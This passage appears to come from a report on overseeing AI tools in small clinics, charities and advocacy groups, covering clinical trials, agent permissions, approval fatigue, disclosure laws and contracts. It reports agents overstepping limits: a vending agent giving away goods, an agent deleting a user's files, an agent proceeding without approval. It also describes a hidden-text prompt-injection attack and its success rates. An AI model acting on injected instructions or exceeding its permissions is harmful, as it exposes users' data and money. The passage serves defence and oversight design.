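These results required a lot of expert support. Penda's clinical quality and IT teams worked with the records vendor to fit the tool to Kenyan guidelines and test it before release. They had already audited 100 cases from an earlier version. After launch, they observed clinicians in every clinic and had engineers rewrite slow code so that answers arrived within about three seconds.

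In the first month, clinicians were trained on the tool but not otherwise encouraged to use it. Diagnostic errors were 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower than in the comparison group, but both differences could have been due to chance. Clinicians left red alerts unresolved about as often as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed a respected clinician in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Faster software probably contributed to the drop. OpenAI funded the study, and its employees helped analyze the results and write the paper.

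### What a later trial found

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter trial, run from April to July 2025, that randomized 103 clinical officers across all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The trial measured whether treatment failed within 14 days, which matters more to patients than a physician's rating of the notes. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show that patients did better with it.

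The clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. There was no sign that the tool harmed anyone, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Running the model cost about four cents per patient.

This time nobody added incentives or pressure to follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The pop-up could make clinicians acknowledge the advice, but it couldn't make them act on it. They followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases.

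The two studies measured different outcomes, so the coaching may not explain the first study's better results. Treatment failure was rare, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Individual patients may have gained a lot. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a child home on any other day. The tool prompted her to look again, and a specialist confirmed a condition that may need surgery.

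The two-doctor clinic has no quality team to do what Penda's did. Its vendor could write the prompts and set the thresholds, and the doctors could spend ten minutes a week reviewing the red alerts they had left unresolved. They could also ask for what Penda calls shadow mode, in which the tool records its alerts without showing them. After a month, the doctors would read the alerts beside the notes and decide whether they wanted alerts like these to interrupt them. This would take an hour or two and require medical knowledge but no technical knowledge.

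### When one AI checks another

At Penda, an AI checked the work of people, whose mistakes probably differ from its own. If an AI checks another AI, it may miss the same errors the other makes. Suppose an AI note-taker makes a serious error in 2% of notes and a checker misses 10% of serious errors. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the errors, 2 notes in 1,000 will contain a serious error the checker missed. If both tools rely on the same model and mishear the same drug names, the number could be close to 20.

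A protection built into an AI tool can work in one setting and fail in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a vending machine run by Anthropic's Claude. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Anthropic later used better models and added a second AI as "CEO" to supervise the first, and the machine did substantially better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The newspaper's staff needed no expertise to see that something was wrong, but the supervising AI had not prevented it.

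### Version locks, logs and privacy settings

A version lock keeps a customer on one version of a tool until the customer agrees to change or the vendor retires it. Combined with an update notice, it means staff don't have to discover changes themselves. The clinic could rerun its test cases before the new version reached any patients. The evidence for locks is mostly indirect, from cases such as NEDA's. Agweyu and colleagues also stress that their results belong to one version of one model, so even a good trial is weak evidence about a tool whose model keeps changing. But a lock also preserves old faults along with the behavior that staff have tested.

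Consumer products are less stable. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI began routing tasks for Dots, its personal agents, to different models to save computing power. A customer who tests such an agent may get a different model when they later give it a similar task.

Automatic logs save staff from writing down every output, but they don't prevent anything. A clinical team at Penda chose one figure to watch in the logs, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert, and so discovered within a month that clinicians were disregarding red alerts. A small organization could do the same if the vendor sent it a monthly page with the number of outputs, overrides and unresolved alerts, rather than a 40,000-row file that would probably go unread.

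Privacy settings can keep confidential text away from the vendor. In ChatGPT, a user can turn off "Improve the model for everyone", and Temporary Chat neither saves a conversation to the account nor uses it for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations*. These settings protect a small group best if the vendor or an administrator sets them for everyone, because one volunteer who forgets can expose a member's story.

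Settings can also have side effects. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes an option that requires a passkey or security key to sign in, stops training on the account's conversations, and disables account recovery by email. A six-person charity that turned on this option and kept all its keys with one employee could lose the account when that person left.

Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* questions OpenAI's assurance that users are "always in control" and asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer. An advocacy group that deploys an agent should ask the same about its members' data. When a policy officer lets an agent read her email, it also reads messages from people who have not consented.

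### Agents that send email and spend money

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan and launched them in the UK and the European Economic Area. Forlini reports that Dots can send emails and make purchases without waiting for an instruction, depending on which accounts the user connects. The advocacy group could therefore set one up in an afternoon without involving anyone who understands agents.

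Vendors have become less insistent that users watch agents constantly. In 2025, OpenAI required users of its browsing agent, Operator, to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and had it refuse the riskiest tasks. An agent that works all day in the background can't depend on someone watching, so more of the protection has to come from limits on what the agent can do.

Narrow permissions are the strongest built-in protection. An agent that can read mail but not send it can't email a confidential letter to the wrong person, even if it misinterprets its instructions. Meta's agent, Muse, separates permission to read email from permission to send it (Tom's Guide, *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*). Users can also limit a permission to one task, transaction or time period (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

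OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels for connected apps:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes a change.
- **Allow read actions:** it reads freely but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** it also makes changes that OpenAI's system rates as low-risk.
- **Allow all actions:** it does anything the app supports without further prompts.

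At the third level, the vendor makes a judgment that the policy officer might want to make herself. OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review, but a system that rates actions for millions of customers can't account for which journalist the group avoids.

Permissions fail when they are broader than they look. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that an agent staff use through Slack, a workplace chat service, generally works through a shared account or its builder's account, because Slack can't pause the task for each person to sign in. A volunteer in the channel might therefore get answers from a mailbox that she couldn't open herself. Reducing an app's permissions in ChatGPT also leaves the app connected, so anyone who wants to end its access completely has to disconnect the account.

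Spending caps also limit the damage without anyone having to understand the fault. A monthly cap of $100 would have limited what the vending machine could spend on PlayStations and fish. A cap on each purchase should be combined with a cap on the month's total, because an agent could make forty purchases that are each under the limit. Muse gets a single-use card number from the payment company Stripe for each purchase, according to SiliconANGLE. This protects the real card details, but on its own it doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing.

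Undo helps with mistakes that someone notices in time. Staff can restore a message from the trash or cancel one that the system holds for an hour before sending, but they can't recall a letter that a journalist has read. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, publicly described how an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. A sensible default would let an agent move files to the trash but not empty it.

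### How often people approve without reading

Vendors usually add an approval prompt for actions that nobody can undo. The best published figures on how people respond come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern harmless actions, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

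In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

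An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught 6 that it missed. Together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, so human approval added almost nothing. The experiment covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automated check would have blocked useful work.

This evidence comes from the vendor, and from people working on code that wasn't theirs. A policy officer would surely understand an email to a journalist better than many people understand a computer command. But she would still get tired, and the decline over a session is the finding most likely to apply to her work.

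People appear to pay more attention when they are asked to approve more at once. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single permissions. Some of those rejections must come from users changing their minds rather than noticing a danger. Still, the advocacy group would probably do better to review one list of the day's proposed messages than to answer a prompt every ten minutes.

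Anthropic has since extended automated checking to most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams. According to Meta (2026), a separate agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel can also refer an action to the user. Meta's executives told Axios that people would approve requests reflexively if they received too many.

Automated checks also help against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in an email or web page. A message to the advocacy group might contain an instruction to forward the last ten emails, written in white on a white background. In a comparison Anthropic paid for, Trajectory Labs tried 72 such attacks ten times each on several agents. With automated checks on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With no checks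 or other restrictions, an average of 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models and 19% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies have since released newer models, but the results suggest that the choice of model can matter more than the check. A small organization can't run such a comparison itself.

### A default setup for the advocacy group

The group's agent sorts a shared inbox and answers routine questions. A cautious setup would look like this:

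| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Mailbox | The shared inbox only, not anyone's personal mail |
| Reading, labeling and drafting | Allowed without asking |
| Sending | A person approves each message after checking the address and attachments |
| Forwarding rules and automatic replies | Blocked |
| Deleting | Moves to the trash, which only staff can empty |
| Web browsing | Off |
| Payments | None; if the group needs them later, a separate card with a low monthly cap |
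| Approval request with no answer | The agent waits |
| Use of emails for training | Off |
| Log | A weekly list of messages sent and actions blocked |
| Stopping | Two people know how to disconnect the mailbox |

Forwarding rules need to be blocked because one approval could send out hundreds of messages without anyone reading them. *Security and data*, the documentation for the email assistant Inbox Zero, treats creating such automation as a high-impact action that needs confirmation. Web browsing is off because an agent that reads private mail and visits websites could pass information to a site even if it can't send email. The rule about unanswered requests matters because ChatGPT's agent could in some cases continue when a user didn't respond, according to the AI Agent Index's 2025 description, *ChatGPT Agent*.

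In ChatGPT, the closest preset is "Allow read actions", which OpenAI says an administrator can set for the whole workspace. With this setting, ChatGPT may still ask for approval of drafts, which would bring back some of the fatigue. Staff should also give the agent specific tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* warns against requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

If 12 messages a day need approval, the policy officer can read them together at four o'clock, which takes perhaps 20 minutes. After two months without a serious correction, the group might let the agent confirm meetings with people already in its address book.

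The setup relies more on permissions than on written rules because rules can fail in more ways. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. With a rule against sharing members' personal details, for example, the policy officer might forget to mention volunteers, the agent might not count a photograph as a personal detail, it might fail to follow the rule, or her Friday check might miss the breach. If the agent can't send anything by itself, how it interprets the rule and whether it follows it matter much less.

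### Which defaults replace skill

| Default | Oversight task it takes over | Effect on the skill staff need |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope | Applying known exclusions | Replaces it |
| Narrow permissions and spending caps | Stopping a harmful action in time | Replaces it |
| Automatic blocking by a second AI | Judging each action | Replaces most of it, if someone competent has tested the check |
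| Private by default | Keeping confidential text out of training | Replaces it |
| Sources | Finding evidence | Supports it |
| Confidence scores and routing | Choosing which outputs to doubt | Supports it |
| Explanations | Working out why the tool gave an output | Supports it weakly |
| Judgment entered first | Resisting automation bias | Supports it |
| Safety-net alerts | Spotting likely errors | Supports it |
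| Approval prompts and undo | Catching a bad action | Supports it, less so as prompts multiply |
| Version locks | Preventing untested changes | Supports it by giving staff time to test |
| Logs and update notices | Keeping a record | Only records |

The defaults that replace skill all work by preventing actions. They suit the advocacy group, whose main danger is an action that should never happen. They help the housing charity much less, because no permission or cap would move an overcrowded family up the list. The charity depends on defaults that support a person's judgment for that, and the evidence for those is more mixed.

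### Objections to relying on defaults

Vendors have reasons to choose defaults that sell. The pauses that reduced over-reliance most were the ones people liked least, so a company that adds them risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Axios reports that Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce in Muse, which would give it a reason to make buying easy. Meta can also use people's queries to its models unless they opt out. Anthropic's automated checks let its agent work longer without interruption, and business teams that adopted them complete about 25% more code changes. A safer product can also be more profitable, so Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't discredit its results. But outsiders should repeat the experiment, and customers should put the settings they rely on into the contract.

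Alert fatigue is harder to solve because even a good checker raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 triage results, 20 of which are wrong. If it catches 60% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct results, it raises 61 alerts, of which 12 are genuine. A doctor who finds four in five alerts needless will soon stop reading them. Penda had this problem in testing and raised its threshold for red alerts about missing details in a patient's history. Yet clinicians in the later trial often disregarded alerts even though experts rated most of them appropriate, so better accuracy alone may not keep people's attention.

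Defaults can also suit the vendor's typical customer but not others. Penda had to stop its tool from recommending tests that its clinics couldn't perform. The housing charity's tool might email every applicant a copy of their answers, which would be considerate for most people but could endanger a woman planning to leave a violent partner who reads her email. The caseworker would immediately see this risk, which an engineer at the vendor might never think of.

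The charity therefore needs to be able to change defaults, but people can then also remove protections that annoy them. Among Claude Code's users, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a powerful class of commands. A small office could let anyone make a setting stricter and require a second person's agreement to loosen one.

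## What vendors disclose and what contracts shift

The housing charity's caseworker can't allow for a tool's limits unless the vendor discloses them, because she can't discover them herself. Good documentation could therefore make up for some of the expertise she lacks. If the vendor found that its scoring tool ranks families staying with relatives about ten places too low, and said so in the instructions, she could adjust for it immediately. But the vendor would first have to look for the fault and then explain clearly how to adjust for it.

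### What vendors must write down

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and understandable to deployers. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the vendor measured it, foreseeable circumstances in which the system could cause harm, oversight measures, maintenance, and how to collect logs. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people. For the scoring tool, this duty begins in December 2027.

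Colorado's version, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 and is less demanding. It requires vendors to describe a tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and to explain how to monitor it and carry out human review. This information must be "reasonably understandable to a deployer". Vendors must also supply what the charity needs for its letters to rejected applicants, and tell the charity if they withhold any of it. The statute doesn't require them to provide an accuracy figure or results for any group.

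The weak point is the word "known", because a vendor that has never compared overcrowded families with other families can truthfully list no known faults there. Colorado's repealed 2024 law would have given vendors more reason to check, because it required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

Colorado's rule on updates is more useful. Vendors must tell customers about any update likely to affect the tool's output in a way that matters for its intended use, including a change to the default settings. But they only have to do this "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update, so the charity could use a changed tool for a week or two before it knew to rerun its test cases.

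The advocacy group gets nothing comparable under either law for ordinary use of its chat assistant and email agent.

### The US list for health records ends on 28 December

The third list comes from the United States and is about to disappear. It is part of the certification program for health-record software run by a federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that 78% of office-based physicians used certified software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users a list of 31 facts about the tool, often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built the tool, who paid for it, its known risks, its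 training data, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from the software itself.

ONC has finalized its removal of the model card requirement, as Pennic reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The change takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC's summary of its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, listed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven others for revision, including the one that contained the model cards. ONC removed only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

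ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule already address algorithm safety. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in a letter about the proposal, had compared the cards to nutrition labels. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal, and that some thought the cards' real readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. Both sides could be right about who reads the cards, but in a two-doctor clinic, the doctor who is too busy to open a card during a consultation also does the purchasing, and she might well have read it before buying the tool.

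The nondiscrimination rule requires the clinic to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age. The federal list included the use of demographic data, but the clinic will now have to ask vendors for that information. A clinic in Colorado can't rely on state law instead, because SB 26-189 exempts most health providers and also the vendors that handle patient data for them. The federal list never covered everything, and a triage tool that the clinic bought separately from its record software may never have had a card.

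| What the customer learns | EU Article 13 | Colorado SB 26-189 | US health-record list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Yes | Yes, if the vendor knows of them | Yes |
| Accuracy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Results for particular groups | When appropriate | No | Yes, as measures of fairness |
| Training data | When appropriate | Categories only | Yes |
| How to supervise the tool | Yes | Yes | Partly |
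| Period | From 2 December 2027 (list) or 2 August 2028 (products) | From 1 January 2027 | Until 28 December 2026 |

### How much of a real label a non-specialist can use

In 2020 Sendak, Gao and colleagues published a one-page "model facts" label that describes, for clinicians, a tool built at Duke University Hospital. Every hour, the tool estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within four hours. The label is shorter and clearer than most vendor documents.

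Any nurse can understand some of what vendors disclose without technical knowledge. For example, one tool's label warns against using the tool in intensive care because its makers had not trained or evaluated it there.

The performance figures are harder to use. The main one is an AUC of about 0.88, which means that the tool gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't about 88% of the time. The AUC doesn't show how many alerts are false, which a nurse will want to know. A tool with that AUC might catch 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flag 20% of other patients. If 200 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the tool raises 320 alerts, and half are genuine. If only 20 do, it raises 212 alerts, and 16 are genuine, or about 1 in 13. A vendor could easily do this arithmetic for a typical small clinic and print "expect about 12 false alerts for every real one".

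According to the label, users should also test the tool on their own patients, first on past records and then live, before relying on it. That is excellent advice for a hospital with analysts, but the clinic with 40 triage cases a month can't follow it. The most important check therefore still depends on technical work by the customer.

A director can test each line of any vendor document by asking what the office would do differently because of it. With "Do not use for applicants under 18," the office would stop using the tool for those applicants. If a line wouldn't change anything, such as "Validated on a large and diverse dataset," the director can ask the vendor which groups the dataset included and what the results were.

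### Laboratory tests that untrained staff may run

US law has a precedent for letting a manufacturer's evidence replace the user's training. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, some laboratory tests are "waived", including many rapid tests for strep throat and most blood sugar meters. A clinic that runs only waived tests needs a certificate and must follow the manufacturer's instructions, but it doesn't face routine inspections or need laboratory staff, so a receptionist may run the tests.

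To get a waiver for a new test, the manufacturer usually has to convince the FDA that the test is simple and that an untrained person is very unlikely to get a wrong result. FDA guidance recommends two kinds of study. In the first, the manufacturer misuses the test on purpose, for example with too little blood or in a hot room, to check that it still works or at least gives no result. In the second, people without laboratory training run the test in places like doctors' offices with only the written instructions, and the manufacturer compares their results with those of a reliable laboratory method. The guidance suggests at least nine such people across three sites and, for tests that report a number, about 360 patient samples. By the rule of three, if none of the 360 results is dangerously wrong, the rate of such results is probably below 0.8%.

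AI vendors have no such duty. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires them to consider what their customers know, a much weaker requirement than showing that those customers get good results. The vendor of the triage tool could run a similar study. It could give nine doctors from small clinics the tool, the instructions and 360 cases on which a panel of specialists had already agreed, then count how many of the tool's errors the doctors corrected and how many correct outputs they wrongly changed. One study would serve all the vendor's customers and would measure the two rates that determine whether human review helps.

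The comparison works less well for the housing charity, because no laboratory method can establish which family needed a home most. A strep test also stays the same after approval, while an AI tool may change every month, so the study would have to be repeated, at least on a smaller scale, after each significant update.

Even waived tests depend on people following a short sheet of instructions, and many don't. Federal surveyors visited 4,214 waived sites between 2002 and 2004. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2005 that 12% of these sites didn't have the current instructions, 21% didn't routinely check whether the instructions had changed, and 21% skipped quality control the manufacturer required. Earlier, smaller surveys had found quality problems at about half of sites. The surveyors looked at procedures, so these figures don't show how many patients got wrong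 results.

Those sites had a legal duty to follow the instructions for some of the simplest tests in medicine. An AI vendor's instructions are likely to be longer, and rerunning test cases after an update is a chore like the quality control that a fifth of the sites skipped. A vendor that wants customers to follow an instruction should build it into the tool where it can.

### Usage terms that require a human reviewer

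Contracts can also give the customer more oversight work. Large AI companies' usage policies often require human review where mistakes do the most harm.

| Policy | What it requires of customers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy, September 2025 | In consumer-facing uses that affect people in areas such as health care, law, employment and housing, a qualified professional in the field reviews the output before it becomes final |
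| OpenAI's usage policies, October 2025 | No automated high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, employment and medicine without human review; no tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement |
| Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in areas such as housing, health care and social welfare without human supervision |

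These policies require the reviewer to know her field, but not how the model works. A doctor clearly counts as a qualified professional, and an experienced caseworker probably does too. The policies don't give the reviewer anything to review with, such as error rates for the task or an idea of how long a proper review takes. If a wrong output gets through, the vendor can point out that the customer promised to check it, which is a contractual version of Elish's moral crumple zone.

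The maker of a general chat assistant has a fair defense for not designing the review, because it doesn't know whether a customer will use the assistant for a newsletter or a diagnosis. The vendor of a scoring tool has a much weaker defense, because it knows exactly what the tool is for.

OpenAI's terms for individual users go further than its usage policies and forbid using output about a person for decisions that legally or materially affect that person, including housing and employment decisions. Such a ban can matter under Colorado's SB 26-189, which excludes tools that inform people or answer their questions in ordinary language if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and the vendor's acceptable use policy prohibits that use. A policy that only requires human review doesn't seem to meet the second condition. If the advocacy group ignored a ban and used the assistant to rank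 200 job applicants, it would intend the tool for a consequential decision, so the exclusion probably wouldn't protect it.

### Colorado's ban on some indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs or damages. Standard software contracts often require the customer to indemnify the vendor, and a charity director may sign one without realizing how much the charity could owe.

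SB 26-189 limits such clauses in discrimination cases. Suppose a Colorado court finds that the charity's tool discriminated against disabled applicants, awards $100,000, and judges the vendor 70% at fault. The law divides responsibility by relative fault, so the vendor's share is $70,000 and the charity's is $30,000. A clause that made either party pay the other's share would be void, because the ban covers any promise to protect a party from the results of its own discrimination.

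The ban has an exception that small customers could easily trigger. If the charity uses the tool for something the vendor never intended, marketed or agreed to, and the vendor has supplied the required documents, the vendor isn't liable for that use and may enforce an indemnity. The ban also doesn't cover other kinds of loss, so the advocacy group could still have to pay the vendor's costs after a privacy breach. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls for an immediate review of AI contracts because of the ban. Clinics have reason to check theirs too, since the exemption for health providers doesn't extend to the section on liability.

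The law permits insurance, but Bauer notes that exclusions for generative AI appeared in the market in January 2026. The charity should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers decisions made with the tool.

### Who can sue under the EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even without negligence. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

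Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so neither the charity nor the clinic can use it to sue its vendor. The harm must be death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that the person didn't use for professional purposes. A patient who had a stroke at home after the triage tool wrongly labeled them "routine" could have a claim. A family that the scoring tool ranked too low almost certainly wouldn't, because neither losing the chance of a home nor discrimination as such is one of these harms. The family would have to rely on other law, and might find it easier to sue the charity than the vendor.

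The directive addresses the patient's difficulty in proving what went wrong inside a tool. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose evidence. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court may also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if she has shown that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The vendor can rebut these presumptions.

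The vendor can't use its contract with the clinic to limit what it owes the patient, and it can't pay her less on the grounds that a doctor should have caught the error. This protects the patient against crumple zones. But the vendor may still try to recover some of the money from the clinic afterwards, under national law or an indemnity clause, and the patient can sue the clinic separately for negligence.

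The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm from AI more generally. Bauer reports that the Commission withdrew it in February 2025 and plans no replacement.

### The EU's model clauses

Bauer argues that until the high-risk rules apply in late 2027, contracts, if anything, will determine whether the human fallback behind an AI tool is real. The EU has voluntary model clauses that could help. A Commission-supported network of public buyers published an updated set in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others.

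The clauses turn many of the Act's requirements into promises to the buyer. The supplier agrees to manage risks, document the system, provide instructions, make human oversight possible and cooperate with audits. A buyer that uses the clauses now can enforce those promises under the contract before the legal duties begin. The clauses attach to a main contract, which still has to cover price, intellectual property and liability.

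The clauses are designed for public bodies, and a six-person charity could neither negotiate the full set nor carry out the audits. But if a city pays the charity to allocate social housing, the city could make the clauses a condition when it approves or buys the tool. The city has more bargaining power than the charity and may employ someone who can read an audit report.

### Why a promise to pay can be worth more than a document

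Anyone can now use AI to produce a polished risk report in an afternoon, so a buyer without technical knowledge can learn little from how expert the report looks. Bauer argues that a promise to pay if the product fails is still informative, because it costs a bad vendor more than a good one.

To compensate the customer fully on average, a vendor must promise to pay at least *v*/*θ* for each proven failure, where *v* is the customer's loss from a failure and *θ* is the probability that the customer can prove it. If a failure costs the clinic €10,000 and the clinic can prove half of such failures, the vendor would have to promise €20,000. If good logs let the clinic prove 80% of them, €12,500 would be enough. Records therefore make a vendor's promise more valuable, and the receptionist can keep them.

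The vendor must also have the money, and a court must be willing to enforce the clause. According to Bauer, US courts enforce only compensation for actual loss, so the €20,000 promise would probably fail there. Bauer's model is theoretical, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human fallback as a reason to enforce more than that. A small buyer could ask for something simpler, such as paying no fees for any month when a fault forces it to suspend the tool.

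### Terms a small buyer should ask for

Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* advises employers to make sure their contracts cover access to information, updates, data access, records and insurance. For the three invented organizations, six terms would do most of the work:

- **Test results.** The vendor lists the groups on which it tested the tool, with the error rate for each, and names any obvious group it didn't test.
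- **Updates.** It gives 30 days' notice of any change that could affect outputs, including changes to defaults, so that staff can run their test cases first.
- **Records.** The customer can download inputs, outputs and overrides at any time, in a format that opens in a spreadsheet.
- **Faults.** The vendor answers a reported fault within five working days, tells the customer about serious faults that others report, and charges nothing while the tool is suspended.
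- **Liability.** The customer doesn't indemnify the vendor for the vendor's own mistakes.
- **Exit.** The customer can leave on a month's notice after a significant change, and takes its data with it.

The first term is the most valuable because it is the only one that could get the vendor to disclose a limit it had left unstated. It also gives the vendor a reason to look for such limits. A vendor that has to tell a housing charity in writing that its tool was "not tested on families without a fixed address" may decide to run the test.

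The contract term on records lets a customer check whether the vendor is meeting the other terms. In a Medicare pilot, AI vendors in six states help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Drawing on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Medicare pays these vendors partly out of the savings from denials, so a buyer should also ask how a vendor makes its money, which requires no technical knowledge.

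### What a buyer with no bargaining power can do

Most small organizations can't negotiate any of this. They subscribe online and accept terms that the vendor can change. They can still choose between vendors, and they can search each vendor's terms for "indemnify", "human review" and "modify" in 20 minutes. If two scoring tools seem equally good, the charity should prefer the one whose vendor publishes test results and announces its updates.

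The director can also email the vendor before buying: "We plan to use this to rank applicants for rented housing. Is it intended for that, and are there applicants it handles badly?" In Colorado, a vendor's liability and its duty to supply documents depend partly on the uses it has documented, marketed or agreed to, so a written yes could be valuable evidence. A refusal to answer is also useful. She should save the reply with dated copies of the terms and instructions, because the vendor may replace the online versions.

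Paying monthly lets the charity drop a tool without losing prepaid fees. Suppose a tool costs €200 a month, or €1,920 for a year in advance, a 20% discount. If the charity stops after four months, it will have spent €800 on the monthly plan or €1,920 on the annual one. The annual plan is cheaper only if the charity keeps the tool for at least ten months, and it can't know whether it will until it has tested the tool on its own applicants.

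When a vendor won't say how its tool performs, the organization can still limit what it uses the tool for. The charity could let the software check that applications are complete and leave the ranking to the caseworker. The clinic could use the triage tool to collect symptoms before a call and have a person decide who is urgent. Both limits would save less time than the vendors advertise, but the staff would be checking things they can see for themselves.

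## Expertise shared between organizations

A small organization that can't test a tool or bargain with its vendor can share those tasks with others that use the same tool. The gain is clearest in checking for bias. A fair comparison requires 430 patients who speak little English, and as calculated earlier, the two-doctor clinic would need about nine years to see that many. Twenty-five such clinics would together see 100 of these patients a month and reach 430 in a little over four months. If doctors caught only half the errors, the 25 clinics would need about nine months, compared with 19 years for one clinic.

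Pooling helps as much when the tool is updated. Together, the 25 clinics triage 1,000 patients a month. If they already had results for the old version, they could collect 430 cases from the new one in about two weeks, while one clinic alone would need nearly 11 months.

No patient records have to leave the clinics. Each clinic can send four numbers a month: how many results it checked for patients who speak little English, how many of those were wrong, and the same two figures for everyone else. Judging 430 cases in each group at five minutes a case takes about 72 hours, or less than three hours per clinic. Someone with statistical training should design the comparison and interpret it, but this takes only a few days for the whole network.

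The combined totals are useful only if the clinics use the same version and settings of the tool, pick their cases at random and agree on what counts as an error. If one clinic records a result as wrong whenever the patient needed a same-day appointment, and another only when the patient ended up in hospital, adding their figures together won't give a meaningful error count.

Housing charities could pool counts of disabled applicants in the same way. The EU AI Act bans passing on sensitive data used to detect bias, but the ban applies to personal data, so totals are probably allowed. If a charity had only one disabled applicant in a month, the monthly total could identify that person, so quarterly totals would be safer.

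Organizations can share expertise in several other ways. Most of the bodies that provide it can advise, but few can stop a tool.

| Form | Who usually pays | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic network | Members, governments or foundations | Whatever results members send | Nothing; each member decides |
| Accreditor | The organization seeking the certificate | Policies, records and procedures | The certificate, not the tool |
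| Umbrella body or funder | Dues and grants | Tools it pilots and what members report | Purchases it pays for |
| Group buyer | Government or members | Vendors' bids and test results | A vendor's place on its list |
| Outside auditor | The vendor or the customer | Whatever the client provides | Nothing |
| Shared officer | The organizations that share her | Their records and staff | Only what they authorize her to stop |
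| Public help desk | Taxpayers | The question someone sends | Nothing |

### Networks of clinics

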